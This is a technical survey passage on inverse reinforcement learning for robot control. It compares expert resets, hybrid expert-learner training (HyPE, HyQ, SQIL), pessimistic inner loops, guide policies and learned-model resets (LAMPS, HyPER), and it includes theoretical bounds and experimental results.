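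Their policy network had a memory of recent frames, which an emulator's saved state does not include. Before each rollout, they fed the network the part of the demonstration leading up to the starting state, and excluded that part from training. Any policy with memory needs a similar step after a reset.

Resets do not require the expert's actions. *Backplay* (2018), which uses a similar backward schedule, needs only the demonstrated states. Salimans and Chen found the gradual schedule vital, whereas NRMM draws time steps uniformly from the start of training. The difference may arise because their game gives rewards rarely, while a discriminator usually scores every step.

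### Generated resets and the move to a real robot

More recent work builds reset states without any demonstrations. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, present OmniReset, a system for tasks such as inserting a peg or screwing a leg onto a table. The user specifies the object to move, its goal and the robot's workspace. The program then generates four kinds of starting state:

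- the object on the table and the gripper anywhere in the workspace
- the gripper close to the object
- the object in the gripper's grasp, in mid-air
- the object at or near its goal, with the gripper touching it.

The program checks each state for collisions and runs the simulator for a few steps to let the objects settle. It rejects invalid states, because they can cause unphysical behaviour that destabilises training. The same filter would be useful for demonstrations from a real robot, where a small measurement error can put a finger inside an object.

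OmniReset trains on all four kinds of state from the beginning. The learner still masters the states near the goal first and the full task last, even though no schedule sets that order. Yin and colleagues found that this requires a very large number of parallel simulations, which may be why Salimans and Chen needed a schedule and OmniReset does not.

Another experiment compared OmniReset with methods that were given 100 successful demonstrations. Two of these methods reset the learner to demonstrated states. The methods with demonstrations made some progress when the object always started in a small patch of the table. When it could start anywhere in an area 300 times as large, they learned to finish the task from near the goal but struggled from the normal starting positions. This suggests that resetting to demonstrated states can fail when the demonstrations cover the range of starting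 positions too sparsely.

IRL still needs demonstrations despite this result, because it learns its reward from them, whereas OmniReset already has a reward for success and for moving the object closer to its goal. But an IRL system could also reset to generated states, much as Swamy and colleagues suggest adding states from less skilled behaviour.

A policy trained with resets does not need them after training, so it can run on a robot that nobody can reset. To transfer a policy to a real robot, Yin and colleagues first train one in simulation that receives the exact positions of all objects. They then use it to generate 80,000 simulated episodes with rendered camera images, and train a second policy to choose the same actions from the images alone. The second policy runs on the real robot without further training.

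To prepare for the differences between simulation and reality, they match the simulated motors to measurements from the real ones. They also vary the lighting, textures, camera positions, friction and object masses during training. The success rates were:

| Policy | Peg | Table leg | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions, simulation | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Camera images, simulation | 55% | 44% | 84% |
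| Camera images, real robot | 85% | 56% | 15% |

Success in simulation was a poor predictor of success on the robot. The camera policy did better on the real peg than in simulation, but far worse on the real drawer than in simulation. About three-quarters of the successful peg insertions took more than one attempt, so the policy had learned to recover from mistakes. Cloning from 100 real demonstrations succeeded only about 2% of the time, but that is far less data than the 80,000 simulated episodes.

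### What theory says resets buy

General theory about resets assumes either a fixed reward or no reward. None of the results below covers a reward player that changes the reward between rounds, so they do not directly give guarantees for IRL.

Mhammedi and colleagues show that, with a local simulator, their algorithm SimGolf needs only polynomially many episodes under two assumptions. The first is that the learner has a class of value functions that contains the optimal one. The second is that the environment has low *coverability*, meaning that some distribution covers every policy's visits to within a small factor. The learner need not know this distribution. Previous algorithms without resets needed a considerably stronger condition on the class of value functions.

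The benefit comes from sampling the same situation repeatedly. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2, so the correct prediction is 1. Each outcome differs from this prediction by 1, so the average squared error is 1 even though the prediction is perfect. A learner that can return to the original state and repeat the action can see that the outcomes average 1, so the prediction has no error.

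SimGolf would take too much computation to run in practice. Mhammedi and colleagues also give a more efficient algorithm, RVFS, which needs a stricter form of coverability and stronger assumptions about the value functions.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead consider learners that have a class of policies and no class of value functions. The goal is to find nearly the best policy in Π under a fixed reward:

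| Access | Episodes or queries needed |
|---|---|
| Normal starts only | Exponential in H in the worst case |
| Local simulator or generative model | Still exponential in the worst case, even with low coverability |
| Fixed distribution μ with good coverage | Polynomial if Π also satisfies policy completeness; exponential in the worst case with no condition on Π |
| Hybrid resets | Polynomial in Block MDPs, if μ meets a stricter coverage condition |

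Policy completeness means that, for every policy in Π, Π also contains the policy that makes the best possible choice at any one time step. If Π is only known to contain an optimal policy, PSDP and conservative policy iteration can fail, and it is not known whether resets from μ are enough. A *Block MDP* is an environment with a small number of hidden states, where the learner sees a detailed observation, such as a camera image, that only one of those states could have produced.

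The exponential result for a generative model uses a combination lock. One unknown sequence of H actions earns the reward, and any wrong action leads to a losing branch. The learner almost never sees the same observation twice, so it cannot tell which branch it is on. Choosing states freely doesn't help, because observations from the losing branch vastly outnumber those from the winning branch. With H = 20, a random observation from a given step has about a one in a million chance of being on the winning branch. The proof covers deterministic algorithms that return a policy from Π.

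A single demonstration would supply a winning observation at every step, which a generative model does not. The learner could then work backwards from the last observation, as in the tree with one rewarded leaf.

The exponential result for a fixed distribution has a different cause. In that case, μ includes states that no policy can reach from the normal start, and their rewards are the reverse of those in the corresponding reachable states. Every fixed sequence of actions earns the same reward when averaged over μ, so the rollouts can't be used to identify the best sequence. States the expert actually visited are all reachable, but a faulty restore can introduce unreachable ones, as it did when the robot lost its key.

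With hybrid resets, the learner can return to the same observation many times and use the rewards that follow to work out which hidden state produced it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' algorithm uses this to get around the decoys.

Resets can also make the computation easier. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, study which supervised learning problems an algorithm for Block MDPs must be able to solve. Under a mild technical condition, an algorithm without resets must learn to predict from pairs of observations. For an algorithm that can return to observations it has already seen, predictions from single observations are enough. The learner fixes one earlier observation and one action, collects many possible successors, and trains a classifier to recognise them. Because the earlier observation stays fixed, the classifier needs only the later one as input. Under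 a standard cryptographic assumption, predicting from single observations is not enough without resets.

Without using a reward, Rohatgi and Foster's algorithm searches for a set of policies that together reach every hidden state about as often as possible. Such a set would help an IRL learner optimise any candidate reward, but finding it requires exploring the whole environment, which expert resets are meant to avoid.

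## Training on expert and learner data together when resets are impossible

Nobody can reset a physical robot to the middle of a stride, but it can still learn from a recording of one. Each step of a demonstration gives a *transition*, made up of a state, the expert's action and the next state. A transition shows how the environment responds to an action no matter who took it, so the learner can use expert transitions to estimate values without visiting those states itself. Hybrid training fits the learner's value function on a mixture of expert and learner transitions.

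Suppose the candidate reward in the maze is 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere. The demonstrations show the expert stepping from the twelfth cell to the exit and staying there for eight steps, so that move is worth 8. The move that leads to the twelfth cell is therefore also worth 8, and so on back to the entrance. The robot can work this out before it moves, but it has to interact with the maze to learn what the other moves lead to.

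### HyPE

Ren and colleagues turn this idea into an IRL algorithm called HyPE (Hybrid Policy Emulation). Their implementation uses Soft Actor-Critic, which keeps past transitions in a *replay buffer* and trains on random batches from it. HyPE repeats these steps:

1. Take a gradient step on the reward, so that it scores the expert further above the current policy.
2. Run the policy from the normal start and store its transitions.
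3. Draw a batch that contains both learner and expert transitions.
4. Score every transition in the batch with the current reward.
5. Fit the value function, so that its prediction for each transition matches the reward plus the predicted value of the next state.
6. Adjust the policy towards actions with higher predicted values.

Steps 2 to 6 form the inner loop and run many times for each reward update. In the locomotion experiments, Ren and colleagues updated the reward every 10,000 interactions, using four learner episodes each time.

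Step 4 has to relabel the expert's transitions because demonstrations contain no rewards. Relabelling the learner's older transitions is optional, but it keeps the value function from fitting several past rewards at once.

### HyQ, the algorithm behind the guarantee

The proof for HyPE replaces Soft Actor-Critic with HyQ, an algorithm for known rewards that Song, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid RL*, introduced. HyQ has no separate policy and always takes the action with the highest predicted value. Each of its M iterations has three steps:

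1. Run the current policy and store one new transition for each time step.
2. At the last time step, fit the predicted values to the rewards by least squares, using all expert and learner transitions collected so far.
3. Work back to the first time step, fitting each prediction to the reward plus the highest predicted value one step later.

The *Bellman error* is the difference between a prediction and the target in step 3. HyQ only needs this error to be small on the expert's transitions and on its own. To see why, let V be the total that HyQ predicts for a whole episode. The gap to the expert then splits into two parts:

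J(π_E, f) − J(π, f) = [ J(π_E, f) − V ] + [ V − J(π, f) ]

The first part is small if the Bellman error is small on the expert's transitions, and the second part is small if the error is small on the learner's transitions. If the expert scores 8, HyQ predicts 7.9 and the learner scores 7.7, the gap is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Predictions for states that neither the expert nor the learner visits don't enter the calculation.

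In each iteration, therefore, if the predictions are accurate along the learner's own path, the learner is already about as good as the expert. Otherwise, it has just collected the transitions that correct the predictions.

The number of corrections can still be large. In the tree with one rewarded leaf, suppose the candidate reward is on the expert's leaf. The demonstrations show that the expert's move is worth 1 at each of the ten states on the expert's path. If the value function predicts 0 for every untried move, the learner follows the expert immediately, but if it predicts 1.2, the learner tries one of those moves, finds no reward and corrects the prediction. When every leaf has its own entry in a table, each correction applies to only one leaf, and the learner may have to make about a million corrections.

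HyQ also needs enough expert data in every update. If a buffer held 1,000 expert transitions and a million learner transitions, only about one in four batches of 256 would contain an expert transition, and the value function could lose what it learned from the demonstrations. In the theoretical version of the algorithm, Song and colleagues keep at least as many expert transitions as learner transitions. In the practical version, they use a fixed number of expert transitions in each update. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) also notes that successful hybrid methods preserve the recorded information throughout training, although its own method uses demonstrations to choose reset states.

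Song and colleagues tested HyQ with the true reward on Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game on which Salimans and Chen trained an agent using resets. Given 100,000 recorded transitions, HyQ learned nearly ten times faster than an exploration method designed for the game. It also worked when half of the transitions came from a random policy, whereas cloning failed completely on that data.

### What the guarantee assumes

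The guarantee for HyQ requires two conditions beyond good coverage of the expert's behaviour.

*Bellman completeness* means that the class of value functions can represent the result of every fitting step. If any function in the class is used to predict values at the next time step, the reward plus the highest predicted value must also be a function in the class. A table with one entry per state and action always meets this condition. A class that gives two cells the same value fails it if one cell leads to the exit and the other to a dead end. Because the calculation includes the reward, an IRL system needs the condition to hold for every reward that the reward player chooses.

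*Low bilinear rank* means that a small number d of quantities determines the average Bellman error of any value function under any policy the algorithm might run. After the learner has corrected its predictions under roughly d sufficiently different policies, few large errors remain. With a table of values, d is at most the number of state-action pairs, which may be manageable in a maze but grows exponentially with H in the tree.

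Under these conditions, Ren and colleagues combine HyQ with the reduction to expert-competitive policies and obtain this bound for N outer rounds:

J(π_E, r) − J(π̄, r) ≤ H² · O(1/√M) + H · Reg_f / N

Here M is the number of HyQ iterations in each outer round, and Reg_f is the reward player's regret. The O(1/√M) term omits factors that depend on the rank d, the size of the class of value functions, and a measure of how well the demonstrations cover the expert. When the recorded transitions come from the expert, this coverage measure can be as large as √H, so the true dependence on the horizon may be somewhat worse than H².

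Ren and colleagues say that avoiding compounding errors takes about H² inner iterations. The first term then grows in proportion to H, but it may still be large. If H = 100 and the hidden constant is 1, the term is 100 after 10,000 iterations. Reducing it to 5 takes 4 million iterations, or 400 million interactions per outer round if each iteration uses one episode.

The guarantee for expert resets is stronger because it holds in any environment, including the tree, provided the policy class, reward class and action set are finite. HyPE's guarantee needs a low bilinear rank, a condition researchers originally developed to identify environments where learning without any demonstrations takes a modest number of samples. Learning in those environments was still computationally difficult, since the known methods relied on exploration strategies that can be intractable. *Leveraging Offline Data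 in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes HyQ as the first computationally efficient algorithm for this setting, assuming a solver for least squares. The theory therefore shows that demonstrations make learning easier to compute, but not that they turn an exponential search into a polynomial one.

### The MuJoCo comparison

Ren and colleagues tested HyPE on four simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine: Ant, Hopper, Humanoid and Walker. Every method received 64 expert demonstrations, enough to make a shortage of data unlikely. The simulator added random actions, as in the 2023 locomotion experiments, and each model-free method had a million interactions and ten random seeds. The baselines were:

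- behavioural cloning
- MM, a standard IRL algorithm without resets
- BC-Reg, which is MM with an added cloning loss on the policy
- IQLearn, which learns a value function and infers the reward from differences between successive values
- FILTER.

HyPE reached expert performance much faster than the baselines, and its lead grew on the harder tasks. IQLearn did worse than behavioral cloning on some robots and was unstable on others. HyPE and FILTER have the same worst-case bound on final performance, so the theory does not predict HyPE's advantage over FILTER. FILTER and MM used the settings from the 2023 paper, except with less frequent reward updates, while HyPE had its own settings. Tuning could therefore explain some of the difference.

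### Do the expert's actions explain the advantage?

Ren and colleagues suggest that HyPE beats FILTER because it uses the expert's states and actions, whereas FILTER uses only the states. Their experiment gives limited support for this. HyPE also beat cloning, BC-Reg and IQLearn, which all use the expert's actions, so using the actions is not enough to match HyPE's performance.

HyPE also trains on the expert's states more often than FILTER does. If half of each batch comes from the demonstrations, half of the states are the expert's. In FILTER, only the first state after an expert reset is guaranteed to be an expert state. A cleaner test would have FILTER take the expert's recorded action immediately after each reset, which would add the expert's actions and leave the rest of the algorithm almost unchanged.

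Wu and Choudhury (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*. They add two techniques to MaxEnt IRL with a Soft Actor-Critic inner loop. The first, *expert replay*, fills half of each training batch with expert transitions. The second changes how the learner values the expert's states.

Soft Actor-Critic normally estimates the value of the next state from the action its own policy would take there. Early in training that action is often poor, so the estimate is too low even when the state is good. *Expert bootstrapping* also considers the action that the expert took next. If Q_E is the predicted value of the expert's next action and Q_L that of the learner's, the estimate becomes

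α · log( exp(Q_E/α) + exp(Q_L/α) )

Here α sets how soft the maximum is, and has nothing to do with FILTER's reset probability. With α = 1, Q_E = 10 and Q_L = 4, the estimate is about 10 instead of 4. The table shows how many iterations each version took to reach 70% of the expert's score:

| Task | MaxEnt IRL | With expert replay | With replay and bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 |
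| HalfCheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 |
| Walker | 296 | 160 | 88 |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 |

Each iteration used 5,000 interactions to train the policy and another 10,000 to train the reward, so training on Hopper took about 105,000 interactions with both additions and 1.9 million without them.

Expert replay adds both states and actions, so the third column can't separate their effects. Bootstrapping adds only the next actions for states already in the buffer. It helped on every task and accounted for nearly all of the gain on HalfCheetah. Wu and Choudhury also checked that changing α without bootstrapping did not produce the same improvement. These results make Ren and colleagues' explanation more plausible, but they come from a different algorithm and do not measure how much of HyPE's lead over FILTER comes from the actions.

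Unlike cloning, expert replay lets the learner find out what happens after a mistake. Wu and Choudhury tested this in a small tree where the learner took a random action 20% of the time and could climb back up after a wrong turn. The demonstrations contained no wrong turns. The cloned policy couldn't recover from one, while the policy trained with expert replay learned to return to the expert's path.

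### SQIL: mixing data without a learned reward

An earlier method, *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019), mixes the data more simply. It gives every expert transition a reward of 1 and every learner transition a reward of 0, and trains a value function on equal numbers of each, with no discriminator or outer loop. Value spreads backwards from the demonstrated states, so the learner tends to choose actions that bring it back to them.

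The fixed rewards become less informative as the learner improves. A perfect imitator produces the same transitions as the expert, so each transition has reward 1 half of the time and reward 0 the other half, averaging 1/2. Reddy and colleagues found that this did no harm if they stopped training once the value function's error had levelled off. SQIL beat cloning and was competitive with GAIL on image-based games and control tasks.

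SQIL is easy to add to existing code, but it doesn't produce a reward that is usable in another environment. Its reward never changes in response to the learner's remaining mistakes, so HyPE's guarantee does not apply to it.

### Pessimism about untried actions

A learner can learn from expert replay that the expert's actions are good, but not that other actions are bad. Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner in a tree may still try every path to rule out the bad ones. They therefore assign low values to actions missing from the data. In the tree, only the leftmost moves appear in the demonstrations, so every other move gets a low value and the learner goes left without searching.

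Algorithms for *offline reinforcement learning*, which learn from a fixed dataset, already have this kind of pessimism to stop them from overrating untested actions. Wu and colleagues put four of them in the inner loop: CQL, IQL, AWAC and LB-SAC. The dataset starts with the demonstrations and grows as the learner acts. The table gives the average number of iterations until the policy held 90% of the expert's score for five iterations in a row:

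| Inner loop | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic with expert replay | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

The pessimistic methods were faster in 14 of the 16 comparisons, though AWAC's lead on Hopper is well within the noise. Only CQL was clearly faster on all four tasks. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of pessimism somewhat, because the pessimistic methods' learning rates were tuned for each task, while Soft Actor-Critic used the same rate throughout. Each result is also an average over only three or four seeds.

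Pessimism could leave the learner unprepared for its own mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah by replacing 1% of actions with random ones. CQL reached 107% of the expert's score, Soft Actor-Critic with expert replay reached 100%, and cloning reached 78%. The pessimistic learner can recover because its own transitions are added to the dataset, so states it has visited no longer count as unknown. Wu and colleagues are less sure that pessimism is right when the learner cannot copy the expert and has to take a different route.

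### Reaching the expert's states by acting

A learner can also practise later parts of a task if another policy takes it there first. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) use a *guide policy*, such as a cloned one, to control the first h steps of each episode, and the learner controls the rest. At first h is close to H, and it shrinks whenever the combined policy performs well enough. The learner therefore trains on the last steps first, as in MMDP, and a simplified version of the method is the same as PSDP.

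Using a guide takes more interactions than resetting, because the guide must play from the root on every attempt. In the ten-step tree, trying four actions at each of the expert's ten states takes 220 interactions with resets. If a guide plays the expert's moves to reach those states, each of the 40 attempts takes ten steps, so the total is 400, still far fewer than an exhaustive search needs. Uchendu and colleagues prove a polynomial bound for small state spaces, provided the guide visits the states on a good route often enough.

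The experiments used simulated robot grasping, with a known reward for success. The QT-Opt baseline started with the same demonstrations in its replay buffer. With only 20 demonstrations, QT-Opt never learned to grasp, but adding a guide raised its success rate to 91%. With 200 demonstrations, it reached 92% with or without the guide. A guide therefore seems most useful when demonstrations are scarce. Choosing h at random led to similar final scores but slower learning at first.

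Initializing the learner with a cloned policy works much less well than using a guide policy. Uchendu and colleagues show that performance drops after this initialization, because an untrained value function produces bad policy updates that erase what the policy had learned.

The guide has to stay on the route long enough to be useful. If it leaves the route with probability 0.01 at each step and cannot return, it is still on it after 500 steps in fewer than 1% of episodes. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also stresses that the method's success depends on how many steps the guide takes.

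*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Cago, which trains a policy to reach a goal given as input and doesn't need a guide. Cago counts how often the learner has come close to each demonstrated state. It finds the latest state with enough visits, for example 100, and picks a goal near that state in the demonstration. If the state is at step 400 of 1,000 and the window extends 10% of the demonstration in each direction, the goal comes from steps 300 to 500. Once the learner reaches the goal, a cloned policy takes over and explores further.

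Duan and colleagues tested Cago on 11 simulated manipulation tasks, with 10 or 20 demonstrations per task. Cago beat every baseline on the five hardest tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, and it was the only method with high success rates on three tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark. Always choosing the demonstration's final state as the goal worked much worse. Cago trains its policy inside a learned model of the environment, but one of the baselines used the same kind of model and did far worse, so the model alone does not explain the result.

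Cago still needs to start each training episode from the initial state of a demonstration, but it never starts from a later one. Neither Cago nor the guide-policy method learns a reward from the demonstrations. An IRL system could use their way of collecting data, but their results don't show how well it would work while the reward keeps changing.

### Problems with the expert data

Hybrid training requires demonstrations that record the expert's actions. A video of a person opening a drawer shows the states but not the motor commands a robot would need, so HyPE cannot use it directly. Ren and colleagues recommend FILTER for demonstrations without action labels, if the environment can be reset. If it can't, the demonstrated states can still serve as goals, but Cago's cloned explorer would need a replacement. A random explorer did worse than the cloned one in Duan and colleagues' tests.

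Expert data can also make the expert's actions look better than they are. Wu and Choudhury found that training on expert transitions alone worked worse than training on an even mixture. They suggest that predicted values drift upwards without learner data showing that other actions earn less. Expert shares of 25%, 50% and 75% all worked and none was consistently best, so they recommend 50%. Bootstrapping also adds a small upward bias. If the expert's and learner's next actions are both worth 10 and α = 1, the formula gives 10.69.

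A different bias appears when the demonstrations come from an easier environment. Suppose the expert walked along a cliff edge on a calm day and never slipped, while the learner walks there on a windy day and has a 10% chance of slipping. A value function trained on equal amounts of expert and learner data from the edge will reflect a 5% chance. Suppose also that the penalty is 100 for a fall and 7 for a detour inland. The true expected penalty for walking along the edge is 10, so the detour is better, but the value function's estimate is 5, which makes the edge look better. More data will not fix this while the mixture stays the same. FILTER avoids the problem because it trains the policy only on transitions from the learner's own environment.

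To detect over-valued actions, one can freeze the reward and compare the predicted value at the normal start with the total the policy collects, using the same discounting and bonuses for both. If the prediction is 90 and the policy collects 40, the value function greatly overestimates the return. Reducing the share of expert data may help, but if the recorded transitions don't match the current environment, it is better to remove them.

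Too few demonstrations cause overfitting. With its locomotion settings, HyPE performs about one update per interaction, using batches of 256. If half of each batch comes from the expert, a million updates use each transition about 2,000 times when there are 64,000 expert transitions, and 128,000 times when there is only a single demonstration of 1,000 steps. The value function can then memorise those transitions and still be unreliable in neighbouring states. Measuring its Bellman error on a few held-out demonstrations, scored with the same reward, will show whether this has happened.

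## Resetting inside a learned model of the environment

HyPE uses the expert's transitions to train a value function. The same transitions can also train a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. A program can start the model from any state by passing that state in as input. Even if nobody can physically reset a robot to mid-stride, the robot can therefore practise from there in the model.

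The learner still has to act in the real environment, both to collect data for the model and to compare its behaviour with the expert's. But most of the trial and error happens inside the model, where a step requires only computation. The risk is that the policy comes to rely on errors in the model.

### LAMPS: local search in the model

Model-based reinforcement learning usually repeats three steps: fit a model to the data collected so far, find the best policy in that model, and run the policy in the real environment to collect more data. In *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023) object to the second step. Finding the best policy in a model can take computation exponential in H, for the same reason that global exploration does. It also favours policies that exploit the model's errors, because the planner tends to choose actions that the model overrates.

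The LAMPS (Lazy Model-based Policy Search) algorithm replaces the full search with a local policy search inside the model, similar to No-Regret Policy Iteration, that starts from states in a given distribution. If those states come from demonstrations, each start is an expert reset inside the model. LAMPS assumes the reward is known.

An extension of the performance difference lemma shows why local search is enough. For any reward f, the real gap between expert and learner splits into three parts:

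J(π_E, f) − J(π, f) = A + B_E + B_L

- A is the advantage of the expert's actions over the learner's on the expert's states, with all values computed in the model.
- B_E is the amount by which the model undervalues the outcomes of the expert's actions.
- B_L is the amount by which the model overvalues the outcomes of the learner's actions.

Suppose the model of the maze wrongly predicts an open passage to the exit from the third cell of the expert's route. A policy trained in the model takes this passage, reaches the exit at step 4 and scores 17 in the model. In the real maze, the robot walks into a wall for the rest of the episode and scores 0, while the expert scores 8. If the model correctly predicts the results of the expert's moves, then B_E is 0, B_L is 17 and A is −9, which add up to the real gap of 8.

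The failed attempt also provides data that corrects the model. In the next round, the model predicts a wall there, so the policy has to find another way. The sum doesn't include errors in cells that neither the robot nor the expert visits. The robot may never discover a real shortcut that the model misses, but the expert didn't use that shortcut either.

The local search makes A small, and fitting the model on both expert and learner data makes the other two parts small. Neither step requires finding the best policy in the model.

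Vemula and colleagues tested LAMPS on simulated robots against a baseline that fits its model in the same way. Both methods train the policy inside the model, but the baseline starts from states its current policy visits, while LAMPS starts from states in a recorded dataset. LAMPS found better policies with fewer real interactions on every robot, and it matched or beat a version of the baseline with twice as many policy updates. It also outperformed the baseline by a wide margin in a maze where the only reward was at the goal. Because the methods differ in little else, this is good evidence that the choice of starting states matters inside a model, at least when the reward is known.

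LAMPS depends more heavily on its starting states than the standard method does. Its guarantee multiplies the policy's training error by a coverage ratio like the one in Kakade and Langford's guarantee, which here compares the expert's states with the starting states. The standard method's guarantee multiplies only the model's error by such a ratio. The ratio is infinite if the demonstrations miss part of the expert's route.

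### HyPER: the same search with a learned reward

Ren and colleagues' second algorithm, HyPER (Hybrid Policy Emulation with Resets), brings LAMPS into IRL. Each of its N outer rounds has four steps:

1. Update the reward as in HyPE.
2. Run the current policy in the real environment from the normal start and store the transitions.
3. Fit the model to a mixture of expert and learner transitions, so that it assigns a high probability to the next states that actually occurred.
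4. Inside the model, reset to expert states from random time steps, run the policy from there, and improve it under the current reward.

Ren and colleagues describe HyPER as LAMPS with an adversarially chosen reward, or equivalently as FILTER run inside a learned model. Because the resets happen in the model, the real environment only has to support ordinary starts. The learner uses the real environment to evaluate its policy and find the model's errors, whereas in FILTER and HyPE it searches there for a better policy.

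Like HyPE, HyPER outperformed the other methods on the four MuJoCo robots, but it used only 150,000 interactions instead of a million. It also used more computation. On Ant, for example, HyPER made 30 policy updates per interaction, or 4.5 million in total, while HyPE made about one. Ren and colleagues chose separate settings for HyPER on each robot but a single set for HyPE, so HyPER may need more tuning on a new task.

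### How model error enters the guarantee

Because LAMPS competes with the expert on average over the rounds, it fits the general theorem about expert-competitive policies. For HyPER, Ren and colleagues obtain

J(π_E, r) − J(π̄, r) ≤ (ε_π + 2√ε_M) · H² + H · Reg_f / N

Here ε_π is the average regret of the policy search inside the model, ε_M is the average regret of the model fitting, and Reg_f is the reward player's regret. The proof assumes that the model class contains the true dynamics, so ε_M also bounds the model's average error.

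The square root arises because the model is fitted by likelihood. This reduces the *KL divergence*, which measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit the outcomes, but the policy's loss depends on the differences between predicted and true probabilities. These differences can be about as large as the square root of the divergence, so a divergence of 0.0001 can correspond to a difference of about 0.01.

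Suppose a robot slips with probability 10% at each step, and the model predicts 11%. The KL divergence is about 0.0005. With H = 100, the model's term in the bound is 2 × √0.0005 × 10,000, or roughly 460, while a policy error of 0.001 adds only 10. Since rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can fall short of the expert by more than 200, so this small modelling error alone makes the bound uninformative.

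For the model's term to fall to 10, its estimate of the probability would have to be about 10.02%. Estimating the probability to within one percentage point takes around 900 observations of the step, but an estimate as precise as 10.02% takes around two million.

The imbalance gets worse with longer episodes. To keep the same guarantee when H doubles, ε_π has to fall by a factor of 4 and ε_M by a factor of 16. The learner can reduce ε_π by practising longer in the model, without further interaction with the environment, but only more real data reduces ε_M. If the model class doesn't contain the true dynamics, part of the error remains however much data there is. Vemula and colleagues keep a separate term for this error in their own bound.

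These are worst-case figures, and in practice short rollouts limit the damage. In the MuJoCo and maze experiments, HyPER's rollouts inside the model grew from 1 step to at most 25. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of a serious error, 78% of 25-step rollouts contain none, compared with about 0.004% of 1,000-step rollouts. Expert resets help because they let short rollouts cover every part of a long episode. The value function still has to estimate the reward after a rollout ends, so model errors can persist in that estimate.

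A low prediction error also doesn't guarantee a useful model. Vemula and colleagues built a small tree in which only the choice at the root matters. One candidate model is wrong only at the root, and the other is right only at the root. Fitting by likelihood always picks the first because it makes fewer mistakes, even though it is useless for choosing the action there.

The LAMPS-MM variant scores a prediction by whether the predicted next state has the same value as the real one, and it came to favour the useful model. But it needs accurate values for the policy inside the model, which are hard to compute in large problems and, in IRL, change with every reward update. HyPER fits its model by likelihood, so it has no protection against favouring a less useful model.

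A check similar to the one for over-valued actions in HyPE is to freeze the reward function and compare the policy's total reward in the learned model with its total in the real environment. If the model's total is much higher, further policy training in that model is likely to make the policy worse. The next step is then to collect more real episodes with the current policy and refit the model.

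### The large ant maze

In Ren and colleagues' hardest test, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a large maze to a goal. They used two standard datasets of recorded movement through the maze, each with 999,000 transitions, and gave every method the same data. The interactive baselines, including MM and FILTER, all scored zero, and behavioural cloning did better.

HyPE sometimes reached the goal but did worse than cloning. When Ren and colleagues added expert resets in the real simulator, it did better than cloning. HyPER did about as well as HyPE with resets, without resetting the real simulator, and it matched cloning with roughly a tenth of the interactions. Ren and colleagues knew of no IRL algorithm that had done better on this maze, even with a resettable simulator.

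For this task, HyPER did not draw its reset states uniformly from the whole demonstration. It used a window that slides backwards as training proceeds. If p is the fraction of training completed, the learner resets to expert states between time steps

(1 − p) · H and (1 − p + 0.05) · H

with the upper end capped at H. With H = 1,000, the window covers steps 900 to 950 after a tenth of the training, 500 to 550 at the halfway point, and the first 50 steps at the end. This is the backward order of PSDP, applied to a single policy. Salimans and Chen moved their starting point only when the agent succeeded often enough, whereas this window moves on a fixed schedule whether or not the learner has mastered the current part. Someone who copies it should check that the policy still performs well from later states after the window has passed them.

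The model also needed a lot of data before training began. With 10,000 or 25,000 recorded transitions, some regions of the maze, including one corner, had almost no coverage, so the model could not be expected to predict what happens there. Ren and colleagues therefore pretrained it on 80,000 transitions and updated it less often afterwards. The saving in interactions does not count this recorded data, so a team that first had to collect 80,000 transitions on a real robot would see a much smaller benefit.

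### What resets contributed on their own

FILTER's score of zero is consistent with its strong results on ant mazes in 2023, because those also relied on hybrid training, which the later experiments left out. A poor choice of α is unlikely to explain the score, because Ren and colleagues used α = 1, the value that had worked best on mazes in 2023.

Four of the methods make it possible to compare the two ingredients:

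| Policy training data | Ordinary starts | Real expert resets |
|---|---|---|
| Learner only | MM: zero | FILTER: zero |
| Expert and learner | HyPE: above zero, below cloning | HyPE with resets: above cloning |

Resets alone made no measurable difference on this maze. Hybrid training alone helped somewhat, and adding resets to it improved the results substantially. The 2023 maze results therefore support combining the two, but they don't show that resets alone solve hard exploration problems.

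The comparison is limited partly because a score of zero can hide progress, since a robot that learns to cover half the maze scores the same as one that falls over at once. The policy optimiser, TD3+BC, also pulls the policy towards the recorded actions in each batch, so adding expert transitions may have worked partly as cloning, as well as improving the value function. Ren and colleagues mention hybrid training only for the 2023 maze results, so the locomotion results from that year still support resets on their own.

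HyPER's results also don't show how much each component contributed to its success. HyPER differs from HyPE in using a model, resetting inside it, and using a sliding window, and the experiments did not test HyPER without resets. The LAMPS comparison better isolates the effect of the starting states, although it used a fixed reward.

### When the model has too little data

With five demonstrations instead of 64, HyPER did poorly on the MuJoCo robots, while HyPE still learned faster than the other model-free IRL methods. Ren and colleagues suspect that five demonstrations are too few to fit an accurate model. They suggest adding data from less skilled demonstrators, from other tasks or from a robot's undirected play. This works because the model only has to predict what actions do, whatever their purpose. For the same reason, a home robot could use one model of a kitchen for every task it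 learns there.

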